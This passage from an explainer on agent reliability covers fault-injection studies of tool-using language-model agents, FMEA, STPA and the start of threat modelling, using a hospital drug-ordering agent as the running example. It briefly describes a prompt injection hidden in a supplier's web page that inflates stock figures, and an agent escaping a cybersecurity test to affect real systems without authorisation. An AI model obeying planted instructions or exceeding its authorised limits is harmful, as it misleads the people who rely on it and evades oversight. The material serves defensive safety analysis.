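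This drop is weak evidence about how agents handle silent faults. About two thirds of the injected faults were explicit errors that recurred on every call, so the experiment mainly tested agents with tools that stayed broken. Some tasks were probably impossible without those tools, so even an agent that behaved well would have scored badly on them. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, too few to draw conclusions about those kinds.

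The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It completed 91 per cent of tasks under faults, compared with 96 per cent for the smaller model, but about half of that gap also appeared in runs without faults. The results are uncertain enough that size could still have a modest effect in either direction. Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models and found that larger ones recovered from faults slightly better. A tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 points more on ordinary task completion and 5 points more on recovery from faults.

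The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost less of their score than those built with the other two frameworks. After a failure, agents on one framework tended to switch tools, while those on the others tended to stop using tools and answer. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since one of the differences was barely significant and the other was not significant. LangChain agents also encountered fewer faults than those on one of the other frameworks.

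### Results on newer models

Many of the models in these experiments were small or old by the end of 2026. Newer ones do well with explicit faults. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents create issues and reports in a working installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects, and then checked what was there. The faults in one set of tests included unsent requests and lost replies. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case that Gupta observed, without extra help. The prompt supplied the exact text to enter, so the agents had to follow a procedure but not exercise judgement.

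Advice about recovery sometimes made agents less successful. In another experiment, it lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 8 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder, and all the losses came during bursts of server errors. An older model, GPT-4o mini, also lost 8 points. It gave up on tasks when it hit a temporary limit on requests, possibly because the advice was to report a task as incomplete if a step remained blocked.

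Silent faults still cause errors in newer models. In the catalogue test by Dip and colleagues, three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 70 per cent of faulted runs, hardly better than the open-weight models. In search tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 all adopted plausible false results about half the time. They did so in 33 to 40 per cent of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

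The catalogue test is hard because nothing in the reply shows that it is wrong. An agent can detect the error only by making further queries. Suppose a catalogue holds 400 records, 90 of them for refrigerated drugs. If the search ignores the condition "refrigerated", it returns a count of 400. If it also ignores "not refrigerated", it returns 400 again, and the two counts add up to 800 instead of 400. Dip and colleagues had software run this kind of check and withhold any count that failed. Wrong answers from the GPT-5.6 models fell to 0.5 per cent, mostly because the agents then said they could not determine the count.

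The same check would miss the hospital's duplicated rows. If every row appears twice, the refrigerated count, the other count and the total all double, so the two counts still add up to the total.

### When an agent had reason to doubt the result

Trusting a false result is a different kind of mistake if the agent has already seen evidence against it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) argues that a test shows an agent relying on a false result despite contrary evidence only if the agent received that evidence before first using the result. The paper tested five models, including two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, in simulated shops and airlines.

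In one test, the agent tried to change a flight reservation. The tool reported success but changed nothing. Agents could discover this by looking at the reservation again, and every test case allowed them to do so before they told the customer anything. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false report |
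|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Agents disregarded evidence they had seen in only the 17 runs. In the other 84, they did not check in time, which could be just as harmful but has a different remedy. Models varied greatly in how often they checked first. GPT-5.6 Luna looked at the reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. GPT-5.6 Terra checked first in 2 of 25 runs and DeepSeek-V4 Pro in none of 30, and both relied on the report every time. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to look again, agents relied on the report in all 115 of the runs compared, up from 76.

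Another of their tests is stronger evidence that agents miss visible contradictions. They changed the return date of a round trip to a date before the outbound flight, which was listed in the same reply. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

By this standard, some of the silent faults that Kraishan's agents missed may have contained no sign of an error. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, but a price that is 20 per cent too high may look normal. The hospital's agent would have reason to doubt the reading of 400 if it remembered reading 220 the day before and knew that no delivery had come, but not if it started each day with no memory of the last.

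### Automatic judges and artificial faults

Language models graded many of these experiments, and how reliable the models are depends heavily on what they judge. Kaynar and colleagues first asked two models to sort runs into types of behaviour, and agreement between the models was mediocre (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58). Kappa rose to 0.91 when the models compared final answers with known correct ones. Kraishan's language-model judge agreed with a human on 86 per cent of trials. In tests by He and colleagues, none of the automatic methods succeeded in much more than half of cases at identifying the exact step at which an agent first relied on a fault.

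*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows that a poor judge can miss most of a rise in agents' errors. Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London, and compared 1,085 such runs with clean runs of the same tasks. Errors rose by 22 points when a program checked the agents' calls and answers against the correct data, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models judged the same runs. The panel had task descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" but not the correct data, so it could not tell whether a temperature was right. The agents used older models, but the problem is in how the runs were graded.

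The scores from Iannillo and colleagues are more prone to this problem than the figures from Kaynar and colleagues, because their judge worked from a rubric. The judge gave 9.8 out of 10 for task fulfilment to an agent that had converted units from memory without using the tools. Such errors would tend to make faults look less harmful than they are.

The faults are also artificial. Yang and colleagues rewrote search results to support one chosen false answer, which an accident would rarely do. Other injected faults have close counterparts in real services. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research databases. At least once, 11 of them returned a normal-looking but wrong or incomplete result, including one count that was 691 times too large. But the researchers chose when to make these mistakes, so the test does not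 measure how often an agent would meet a silent fault in ordinary work.

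## How does failure mode and effects analysis apply to machine learning pipelines and agents?

A fault-injection experiment tests faults that someone has already thought of. FMEA helps people identify those faults by going through the system one part at a time.

In *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022), Barsalou dates failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to 1949 and the US military, and credits Ford with bringing it into the car industry in the 1970s. In *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024), he adds that sources disagree about when FMEA was invented and by which organisation. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) gave military contractors detailed instructions but explicitly excluded software. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a current engineering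 standard, covers products, processes and software.

### The steps, applied to the hospital

Versions of the method differ in detail, but a team analysing the hospital's purchasing agent could proceed like this:

1. List the components and the function of each. The stock database, for example, reports how many units are left.
2. List the failure modes, the ways in which each component could fail to do its job. The database could return nothing, an old figure or a doubled one.
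3. Work out the effects on the component, on the next level up and on the whole system. The database gives a wrong total, the agent delays its order, and the wards go two days without the drug.
4. Find the causes, such as an import script that starts again and copies every row twice.
5. Write down the existing controls, meaning anything that already prevents the cause or detects the failure.
6. Rate severity, occurrence and detection, each from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means that the failure is hard to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN).
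7. Choose actions, and give each one a deadline and a person responsible for it.
8. Rate the failure again once the action is in place.

For the second step, the Department of Defense gave contractors a list of typical failure conditions: an item works too early, fails to start on time, works intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output, or gives degraded output. Only degraded output would naturally cover a silent fault such as the doubled stock figure. A team that relied on this list would probably think of a database timeout before a wrong total.

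Suppose the team gives the doubled figure a severity of 8 because patients could miss doses, an occurrence of 3 because the script rarely restarts, and a detection of 8 because nothing checks the total. The RPN is 8 × 3 × 8 = 192. The ordering tool times out more often, but a timeout does less harm and produces an error message, so the team rates it 4 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives an RPN of 56. The doubled figure therefore has the higher priority.

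The team then has the agent check the database's total against a second count before deciding whether to order. This reduces the detection rating to 2 and the RPN to 48, slightly below the timeout's RPN. The second count has to come from another source, such as a weekly shelf count, because another query to the same table would return the same doubled total.

Severity stays at 8, because the wards still run out if a doubled figure gets past the check. Barsalou explains that reducing severity usually requires a change of concept. The hospital could raise the reorder level from 200 units to 280. With a doubled figure, the agent would then order when 140 units were left, exactly enough for the seven days until delivery. The hospital would have to store more of the drug, but doubling alone would no longer cause a shortage.

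### FMEA for the making of a model

The analysis so far is a design FMEA, which examines the parts of a finished system. A process FMEA examines the steps by which people make a product. If the hospital trained a model to forecast demand, a process FMEA would cover what could go wrong while the team collected and cleaned records and trained the model. Duplicated rows could cause a failure here too. If the dispensing records contained every row twice, the model would learn to predict twice the true demand, and the hospital would order too much.

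Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, adapted process FMEA to machine learning. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and provide a worksheet that already lists failures and mitigations for each step. These are some of the entries:

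| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | Requests take so long that the model learns from outdated data | Specify the season, place or conditions that the data must cover |
| Ingest data | Messages from a sensor get lost | Send them again, and compare with other sensors |
| Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Check automatically for outliers, missing values and duplicate records |
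| Deploy the model | Nobody can undo a bad release | Build in a way to return to an earlier version |
| Deploy the model | The model learns something wrong while in use | Turn off learning after release |
| Analyse feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitor for drift in the data |

The check for duplicate records would catch the hospital's repeated rows before training. Some other pairings are less convincing. Schmitt and colleagues suggest automatic feature engineering (the construction of a model's input variables) as the remedy for badly scaled data, and documentation as the remedy for poor feature engineering. Documentation would help someone trace a mistake but not prevent it. They recommend using the worksheet as a checklist, so a hurried team could accept such entries as controls without asking whether they would work.

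The 2025 work on the method left a proof of concept for later. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) then applied the method to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. It added a stage at the start for defining the problem and analysing hazards to the whole system, and a later stage for constructing the correct answers or rewards from which the model learns. It also introduced new criteria for the three ratings because the usual ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. These applications are useful evidence that engineers can use the method, but the people who applied it also developed it, and examples chosen to illustrate a method can't show how many failures it prevents.

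### FMEA for agents

Microsoft used an FMEA to produce its 2025 taxonomy of agent failures, and in September 2026 three reliability engineers proposed a version of the method for AI systems in general. The AI-FMEA of Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sorts failures into four levels:

- technical components, such as a model, a database or a tool;
- the operational loop, in which an agent may skip a check or retry without limit;
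- the agent's conduct, such as an action that nobody authorised;
- networks of agents and the way people govern them.

One incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that escapes a cybersecurity test. It finds an open network path, keeps going past the intended limits, affects real systems without authorisation, and exposes weak oversight of the test.

They then list twelve failure modes with typical causes, signals that would reveal each one, and controls. Five of them are especially relevant to agents that use tools or work together:

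| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or environment failure | Timeouts, changed interfaces, inconsistent behaviour | More tool errors, longer runs | Health monitoring, automatic cut-offs |
| Unsupported statements | Not compared here | Missing citations, sources that contradict each other | Checks on where information came from |
| Unsafe actions | Unclear instructions, too many permissions, a mistaken target | Attempts to delete data or obtain credentials | Minimal permissions, confirmation, rollback |
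| Poisoned or outdated memory | Stored information that never expires, unresolved conflicts | Reuse of old information | Filtering, expiry, deletion |
| Information lost between agents | Summaries and loosely worded messages | Important facts missing after a handoff | Structured messages with source excerpts |

The signals for tool failure work much better for explicit faults than for silent ones. A doubled stock figure produces no tool error, and it would probably shorten the agent's run because the agent would not place an order. A contradiction between sources, which is listed under unsupported statements, would be a better signal, but only if the agent consults a second source. The memory row covers both an attacker planting false information and a system keeping old information too long, and a team could hardly give both the same occurrence rating.

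The AI-FMEA has no ratings, so it helps a team find failures but not rank them. It is also largely untested. Pan and colleagues present three case studies, on autonomous vehicles handing control back to people, attacks on an image classifier, and simulated errors in a vehicle's perception. These illustrate statistical methods for reliability, not the AI-FMEA, and none involves an agent built on a language model. They say that estimating how often agents fail in use will require records of both the failures and the amount of use, and that these records are still missing.

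*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower idea, the use of FMEA's severity classes to sort alerts from a running agent system. The researchers ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times on 120 sets of synthetic documents, some with planted errors. Fixed rules sent 10,210 findings of marginal severity to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which reduced the number for human review by a factor of 43. But the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues attribute this to defects in how the system's parts fitted together, which hid the smaller errors. The test therefore showed that sorting reduced the amount of review work, but not that reviewers would find the planted errors among the 243 critical findings.

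### Multiplying the ratings

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, brought a basic mathematical problem with the RPN to the attention of quality engineers. The RPN is a product of ordinal ratings, which rank failures but do not measure the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

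The hospital's ratings show how this can produce the wrong order. After the new check, the doubled figure has an RPN of 48 and the timeout 56. Detection is 2 for both, so only severity and occurrence matter. Suppose that each step up in severity means three times the harm, and each step up in occurrence means twice the frequency. The ratio of expected harm from the doubled figure to that from the timeout is then

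$$\frac{3^8 \times 2^3}{3^4 \times 2^7} = \frac{81}{16} \approx 5.$$

The failure with the lower RPN would do about five times as much harm. If each step in severity only doubled the harm, the two failures would do equal harm. The team cannot tell from the ratings alone which assumption is right.

The product can also give the same number to very different problems. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, although the first could kill someone and customers would barely notice the second.

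Defenders of FMEA can reply that the RPN only sorts the list of failures, which is still valuable without it. The Department of Defense's version put each failure into one of four severity categories, from minor to catastrophic, and gave the worst two first priority. Long before it dropped the RPN, the US car industry's standards body suggested in the fourth edition of its FMEA manual that engineers not use the number as their main measure of risk (AIAG, 2008).

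In 2019 AIAG and the German car industry association VDA published a joint handbook, and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists the replacement of the RPN by an "action priority" among its main changes. Engineers still give the three ratings, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A high priority requires the team to act or to justify in writing why existing controls are enough. For a medium priority the team should do one or the other, and for a low priority action is optional. The table published by Barsalou gives these results for the hospital:

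| Failure | Severity, occurrence, detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled stock figure, no check | 8, 3, 8 | 192 | Medium |
| The same, if the team rates severity at 9 | 9, 3, 8 | 216 | High |
| Doubled stock figure, second count | 8, 3, 2 | 48 | Low |
| Ordering tool times out | 4, 7, 2 | 56 | Medium |

A table of this kind needs only the order of the ratings, so it avoids the meaningless multiplication. But it still relies on a judgment, made for cars, about how much severity should count relative to frequency. The hospital's result also depends heavily on whether the team rates a missed dose 8 or 9.

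Barsalou tested how much the change would affect engineers' workload by generating 10,000 random sets of ratings. If engineers had to act on every RPN of 100 or more, a threshold he used only for the comparison, they would have had to act on 5,141 cases, while 3,199 cases had a high action priority. The threshold would have missed 249 of these high-priority cases because their RPNs were below 100. About as many cases had a high or medium priority as met the RPN threshold. Ratings in a real FMEA are not random, so the saving in practice could be larger or smaller.

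### Disagreement and missed failures

Multiplying ratings or looking them up in a table can't correct bad ones, and raters often disagree. Most of the evidence for this comes from hospitals, where staff use FMEA to examine treatments. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (2021), on a radiotherapy technique, each person's highest RPN ranged from 90 to 420. In *Real-time gated proton therapy* (2025), staff gave individual RPNs as high as 320, but the highest average in any group was 207. Averaging can therefore hide one person's serious concern, which may be well founded if that person knows the equipment best.

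Detection ratings seem especially hard to agree on. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), experts from several institutions found it harder to agree on detection than on severity or occurrence, even after discussion. For the hospital's agent, the whole drop from 192 to 48 comes from the detection rating, so a more sceptical rater who gave the second count a 5 instead of a 2 would arrive at 120.

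A team may also leave out an important failure. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), teams at a British hospital trust analysed the use of two antibiotics. They did not list omitted doses, the failure that staff most often reported to the trust's incident database. Their severity and probability scores were also much higher than those derived from the database, and the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated. Incident databases contain only what people notice and report, so the teams' scores may have been better than this comparison suggests. Incomplete reporting does less to explain why the teams missed a failure that staff did report.

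One remedy is to replace opinion with measurement where possible. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (2024) describes how a radiotherapy clinic can estimate occurrence and detection from its own quality-control data. An AI team could do something similar with fault injection, feeding the hospital's agent many doubled figures in a test system and counting how many it catches. Kraishan's experiment suggests that an agent without a separate check notices fewer than half of plausible wrong values, so the team should not give detection a good rating just because a capable model reads the data.

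### Failures that combine

FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. Suppose the stock database overstates the stock by 40 per cent. The agent orders when about 143 units are left, enough for just over seven days, so the delivery still arrives in time. Suppose instead that the figure is right but the delivery takes eight days. The hospital has 200 units when it orders, enough for ten days, so again nothing goes wrong. If both failures happen at once, the drug runs out before the delivery arrives. A team that assessed the two failures separately could rate both as harmless.

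The Department of Defense partly anticipated this problem. It told contractors to treat each failure as the only one in the system, but to add a second failure whenever the first was undetectable. An analyst who applied this rule to the hospital would pair the silent overstatement with a late delivery and find the shortage.

Analyzing failure modes in pairs takes a lot of work. A system with 100 failure modes has 4,950 possible pairs, and teams often lack time even to analyze single failures. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 analyses over six months, completed 8, and abandoned 7 for lack of time. Analyzing only pairs with at least one silent fault would reduce the work, though an agent with many data sources may have many such faults.

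A team also cannot multiply the probabilities of two failures to get the probability of both, since one may make the other more likely. Pan and colleagues describe a simulated vehicle in which an error in one part of the perception system raised the rate of errors in others. Statistical models that treated the parts as independent fitted the data less well than models that did not.

### Errors with no broken part

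A language model can make a mistake even when nothing has broken. Suppose a supplier writes on its page that it "can no longer promise" delivery within a week, and the hospital's agent misreads this as a promise. The page is accurate, the tool that fetched it works, and the model's servers are running normally. The team can list the misreading as a failure mode, but it has little to enter under causes and no part to repair.

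*Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building products with machine learning, explains that learned models have no meaningful functional specification, so it may be unclear what counts as correct. It recommends treating every model as an unreliable component. Engineers can then start from the output and ask in what ways a prediction could be wrong and what harm could follow, whatever the cause. For example, they might require the agent to confirm the delivery date with the supplier before it orders, which would help whether the page was wrong or the model misread it. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (2024) takes a related approach. It adds failure modes for embedded AI components to an existing list and uses an autonomous driving feature as its case study.

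FMEA works best when one wrong output causes the harm. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, yet no single component appears to have failed. The search may have returned the best match in its index, the model may have summarised it faithfully, and the technician may have followed the usual practice. An FMEA organised by component therefore has no obvious row for this accident.

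## How does STPA find hazards when no component has failed?

The hospital could run out of its drug even if every part of its purchasing system worked as designed. Suppose the manufacturer recalls a batch, and the pharmacist puts 100 units aside to send back. The stock database counts everything in the building, as its designers intended, so its total still includes the recalled units. When the total reaches 200, the agent follows its rule and places an order, but only 100 units are usable. The hospital then has the same two-day shortage that the duplicated-rows bug caused.

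System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards in advance. It builds on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when the control that should keep a system's behaviour within safe limits is inadequate. This can happen because a part breaks, or because parts that each meet their requirements interact in a way that nobody foresaw.

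One of their examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected that the spacecraft had touched the ground. These sensors also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. But engineers had started it early to spread the processor's work more evenly. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

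*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same premise to AI, arguing that each AI system might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to hazards. Engineers at Google also use STPA to analyse systems made entirely of software, and the company has adopted STAMP to help keep its online services reliable.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

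An analysis starts with losses, which are any outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the hospital, these could be patients missing doses and money wasted on expired drugs.

The team then looks for hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. The hospital has two:

- **Too little:** the hospital has less usable drug than the wards will need before the next delivery can arrive.
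- **Too much:** the hospital has more of the drug than the wards can use before it expires.

If no order is on the way, the hospital enters the first state when usable stock falls below 140 units, or seven days' supply. A loss does not always follow, since another hospital might lend it some stock, but the hospital cannot count on that. It can control when it orders.

The team should not name a faulty component when it states a hazard. "The database overstates the stock" is a possible cause of a hazard, and a team that began there could overlook the recall, in which the database is correct. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. The first hazard gives the constraint that the hospital must always have enough usable drug to last until a delivery can arrive.

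### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the team draws the system as a set of control loops. A controller is a program, person or organisation that gives commands to achieve a goal. It receives feedback about whatever it controls. Its control algorithm is the way it chooses commands, and its process model is the set of beliefs on which it bases the choice. (Leveson and Thomas use "belief" even for a simple brake computer.) Commands point down the diagram and feedback points up. From top to bottom, the hospital's diagram would contain:

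- the pharmacist, who sets the reorder level, can cancel orders and can switch the agent off, and who receives a daily report from the agent;
- the agent, whose process model includes the amount in stock and any orders on the way;
- the ordering tool, which carries the agent's orders to the supplier;
- the shelves, which the supplier fills and the wards empty.

The stock database sits beside the shelves and sends feedback about them up to the agent.

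Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw. Here, the pharmacist gets the stock total from the agent, which gets it from the database, so a wrong total misleads them both. The pharmacist knows about the recalled units, but no path carries this information to the agent. The diagram also shows what is wrong with a prompt injection on a supplier's page. Suppliers have no authority over the agent, so their pages should only provide information, but a hidden instruction works if the agent treats it as a command.

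### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. It can do so in four ways. For the agent's command "place order", they might look like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent places no order when fewer than 200 usable units are left and none are on the way | Too little |
| Given | The agent places an order when an earlier one is about to fill the shelves | Too much |
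| Too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The agent places an order after usable stock has fallen below 140 units | Too little |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent ends a standing order for 20 units a day while the wards still need the drug | Too little |

The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. A single order has no duration, so the team would need this row only if the agent could set up standing orders. The second type also covers orders for the wrong amount.

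The context has to be the true state of the system. If the team described the late order as one that the agent places "when it wrongly believes that 280 units are left", the description would include one cause of the delay, and the team might miss others, such as an agent that has the right figure but spends a week comparing prices.

The team turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. The third row becomes "If no order is on the way, the agent must place one before usable stock falls below 140 units." The agent cannot reliably meet this constraint using a total that includes recalled units, so the team has a reason to supply a separate figure for usable stock.

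### Step 4: loss scenarios

The team then works backwards from each unsafe control action to find out how it could happen. A controller may break down, have a bad control algorithm or receive an unsafe command from another controller. It may also have a flawed process model, meaning that its beliefs do not match reality. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which feedback can lead to such a flaw, and an attacker could exploit any of them:

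| Why the agent overestimates usable stock | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| It receives a wrong figure | The import copies every row twice | An intruder copies the rows |
| It misinterprets a correct figure | It assumes that recalled units are usable | Hidden text on a web page tells it to add 200 units for a delivery that never came |
| It receives no new figure | The import stops, and the agent keeps using last week's total | An intruder blocks the import |
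| The information it needs does not exist | Nobody records recalls where the agent can read them | A thief takes units, and no record shows it |

In every case the stock level in the agent's process model is too high, which can lead to the same late order. To include security, Leveson and Thomas add only one question at this point, which is how an adversary could have caused the flaw. STPA-Sec, an extension of the method, focuses on attacks.

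Hazards can also arise after a correct command. Suppose the agent orders 300 units but the ordering tool counts in packs of ten, so the supplier sends 3,000 units, enough for 150 days. The agent and the tool both met their specifications.

Leveson and Thomas advise teams to write full scenarios, because a list of single causes hides how those causes combine. A scenario for the hospital could pair a small overstatement of stock with a late delivery. A team could miss this combination in an FMEA of single failures.

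### STPA for systems that learn

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers from 2015 to 2023 that applied STPA to machine learning or robotics. Autonomous vehicles were the most common subject. Only 2 of the papers modelled a system's development as well as its operation, so most of the control structures would leave out a mistake such as training the hospital's forecasting model on duplicated records. All the papers treated a learned model as a single block.

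Qi and colleagues responded with DeepSTPA, which adds the developers' decisions and the layers inside a neural network to the control structure. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns from rewards and compared the result with an earlier STPA of such a system. The new analysis included mistakes by developers, such as a reward function that leaves out some of the system's goals. They rated DeepSTPA more comprehensive than STPA, but slower and harder to use.

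The ratings are weak evidence because the method's inventors gave them, and a larger diagram naturally produces more entries. Some entries also stretch the term "unsafe control action". One is a gap between the network's estimate of a reward and the true value, which could cause a bad command but is not itself a command.

### Rules for an agent's tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Nobody attacked the agent, and the calendar and email tools worked correctly.

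The researchers asked what each affected person values, treated the opposite as a loss and derived requirements from the losses. They then turned the requirements into exact rules for tool calls. One rule forbids emailing people data that is private from them. Another requires the agent to email every attendee directly after any change to an event. Software outside the agent would check each call before it ran. To support these checks, the researchers propose labeling MCP tools with what they can do, how confidential their data is and how far to trust it.

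They tested the rules in Alloy, a language for logical models. Its analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and block the leak if the labels are right. But they did not test a running agent, and the software for intercepting real calls was only planned. The adaptation also leaves out the control structure and the four types of unsafe control action, so it provides no evidence about those steps.

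The hospital would find this approach harder to use, because its main problem is an order that the agent does not place, so there is no call to intercept. A rule would have to start from something the agent does do. For example, it could require the agent to query the recall list whenever it queries stock. Labels would not help much with the duplicated rows, since the hospital would probably label its own database as trusted.

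### STPA applied to a tool that performs STPA

A language model that drafts hazard analyses can also cause harm, for instance by inventing a safety standard. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built such a tool and applied STPA to it. For every command, ordinary code in the tool creates an empty slot for each type of unsafe control action, and the language model has to fill the slot or explain why that type does not apply. They found hazards such as model calls that nobody logs, reports that go out with unresolved errors, and system descriptions that someone has altered to steer the result.

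Tetteh and colleagues wrote 8 principles for governing the tool and 21 for the content of its analyses. They then had the tool analyse itself and searched the text for signs of each principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all 8 governance principles and 18 content principles, while two older OpenAI models covered 3 and 12. The principles were in the prompt, so the models did not rediscover them independently. But the prompt does not seem to have simply supplied the answers. Over three runs, the OpenAI models covered an average of 4.7 governance principles when the prompt contained none of them and 3.0 when it contained all of them.

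In a separate test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes. The 21 principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. No outside safety engineers scored the answers, and the scoring rubric reflected the researchers' own view of what is safe. The researchers had earlier found that coverage of the governance principles jumped under the fullest set of instructions, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

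### Objections to STPA

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and says that engineers use it mainly in fields such as aviation, where lives are at stake. If the pharmacist and the agent each had three commands, the hospital's team would have 24 combinations of command and type to consider before looking for causes. Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons STPA has taken much less time and money than older methods, but they helped to develop it and give no figures.

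*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that language models could automate the repetitive parts of the analysis and make it more consistent. But results from Tetteh and colleagues give reason for caution about consistency. With the same instructions for the same three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The longer list is not necessarily better, and an engineer would still have to review the results.

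Human analysts also disagree. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 experts use three methods for investigating accidents, including CAST, which is also based on STAMP. Agreement between analysts was weak to moderate, though significantly better for CAST than for the other two. STPA looks for accidents that have not happened yet, so its users have even less evidence to work from.

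The procedure does catch some mistakes. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, the team will miss it in the third step, but in the fourth they will ask what happens when that feedback is late or missing. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This completeness doesn't extend to the contexts, which analysts have to think of themselves, so a team that never considers a recall will not find the shortage it causes.

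Critics also object that STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can know them early in a design, that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, and that people are bad at estimating how likely unusual events are. They have seen engineers on real projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there was a plausible way for them to happen. They suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This would not help the hospital much, because three of the four unsafe control actions in its table lead to missed doses. Berger's *STPA Guide* also covers the risk priority number, but using it would bring back the problem of multiplying ratings that only express an order.

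It is also unclear what a language model's process model contains. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, describes a process model as the controller's internal or mental model of its environment. An engineer can list the variables in a brake computer. Part of the hospital agent's process model is just as easy to inspect, because the reported stock appears in the text that the language model works from. But its learned assumptions, such as whether everything in stock is usable, are spread across billions of numerical weights. A language model can also fail to act on correct information in its own reasoning. Models tested by Yang and colleagues mentioned the correct value in their reasoning but still answered with a corrupted one. An analyst could call that a flawed process model or a flawed control algorithm.

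The first three steps avoid this problem because they refer only to the true state of the system. The hospital's order has to go out before usable stock falls below 140 units, whatever happens inside the language model. For the fourth step, the hospital could keep part of the process model outside the language model. Ordinary code could start from the last shelf count, subtract what the wards use, add deliveries and compare the result with the database. This check would catch the doubled total but miss the recalled units, unless someone had thought to subtract them.

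## How does threat modelling analyse inputs that an attacker has chosen?

In STPA, analysts ask about attackers only in the last step. In threat modelling they think about attackers from the start. A team could build a threat model for the hospital's purchasing agent in six steps:

1. Name the assets, meaning anything worth protecting. For the hospital, these include its drug supply, its money and the prices it has negotiated.
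2. Map where data flows and mark the trust boundaries. Stock figures come from the hospital's own database, but supplier pages come from outside, and so does some of the software for the agent's tools.
3. Describe each likely attacker's goals, knowledge and access. A supplier that wants more sales can edit its own page and see which orders arrive, but it cannot reach the stock database.
4. List the attacks that these attackers could attempt.
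5. Rank the attacks by likelihood and harm.
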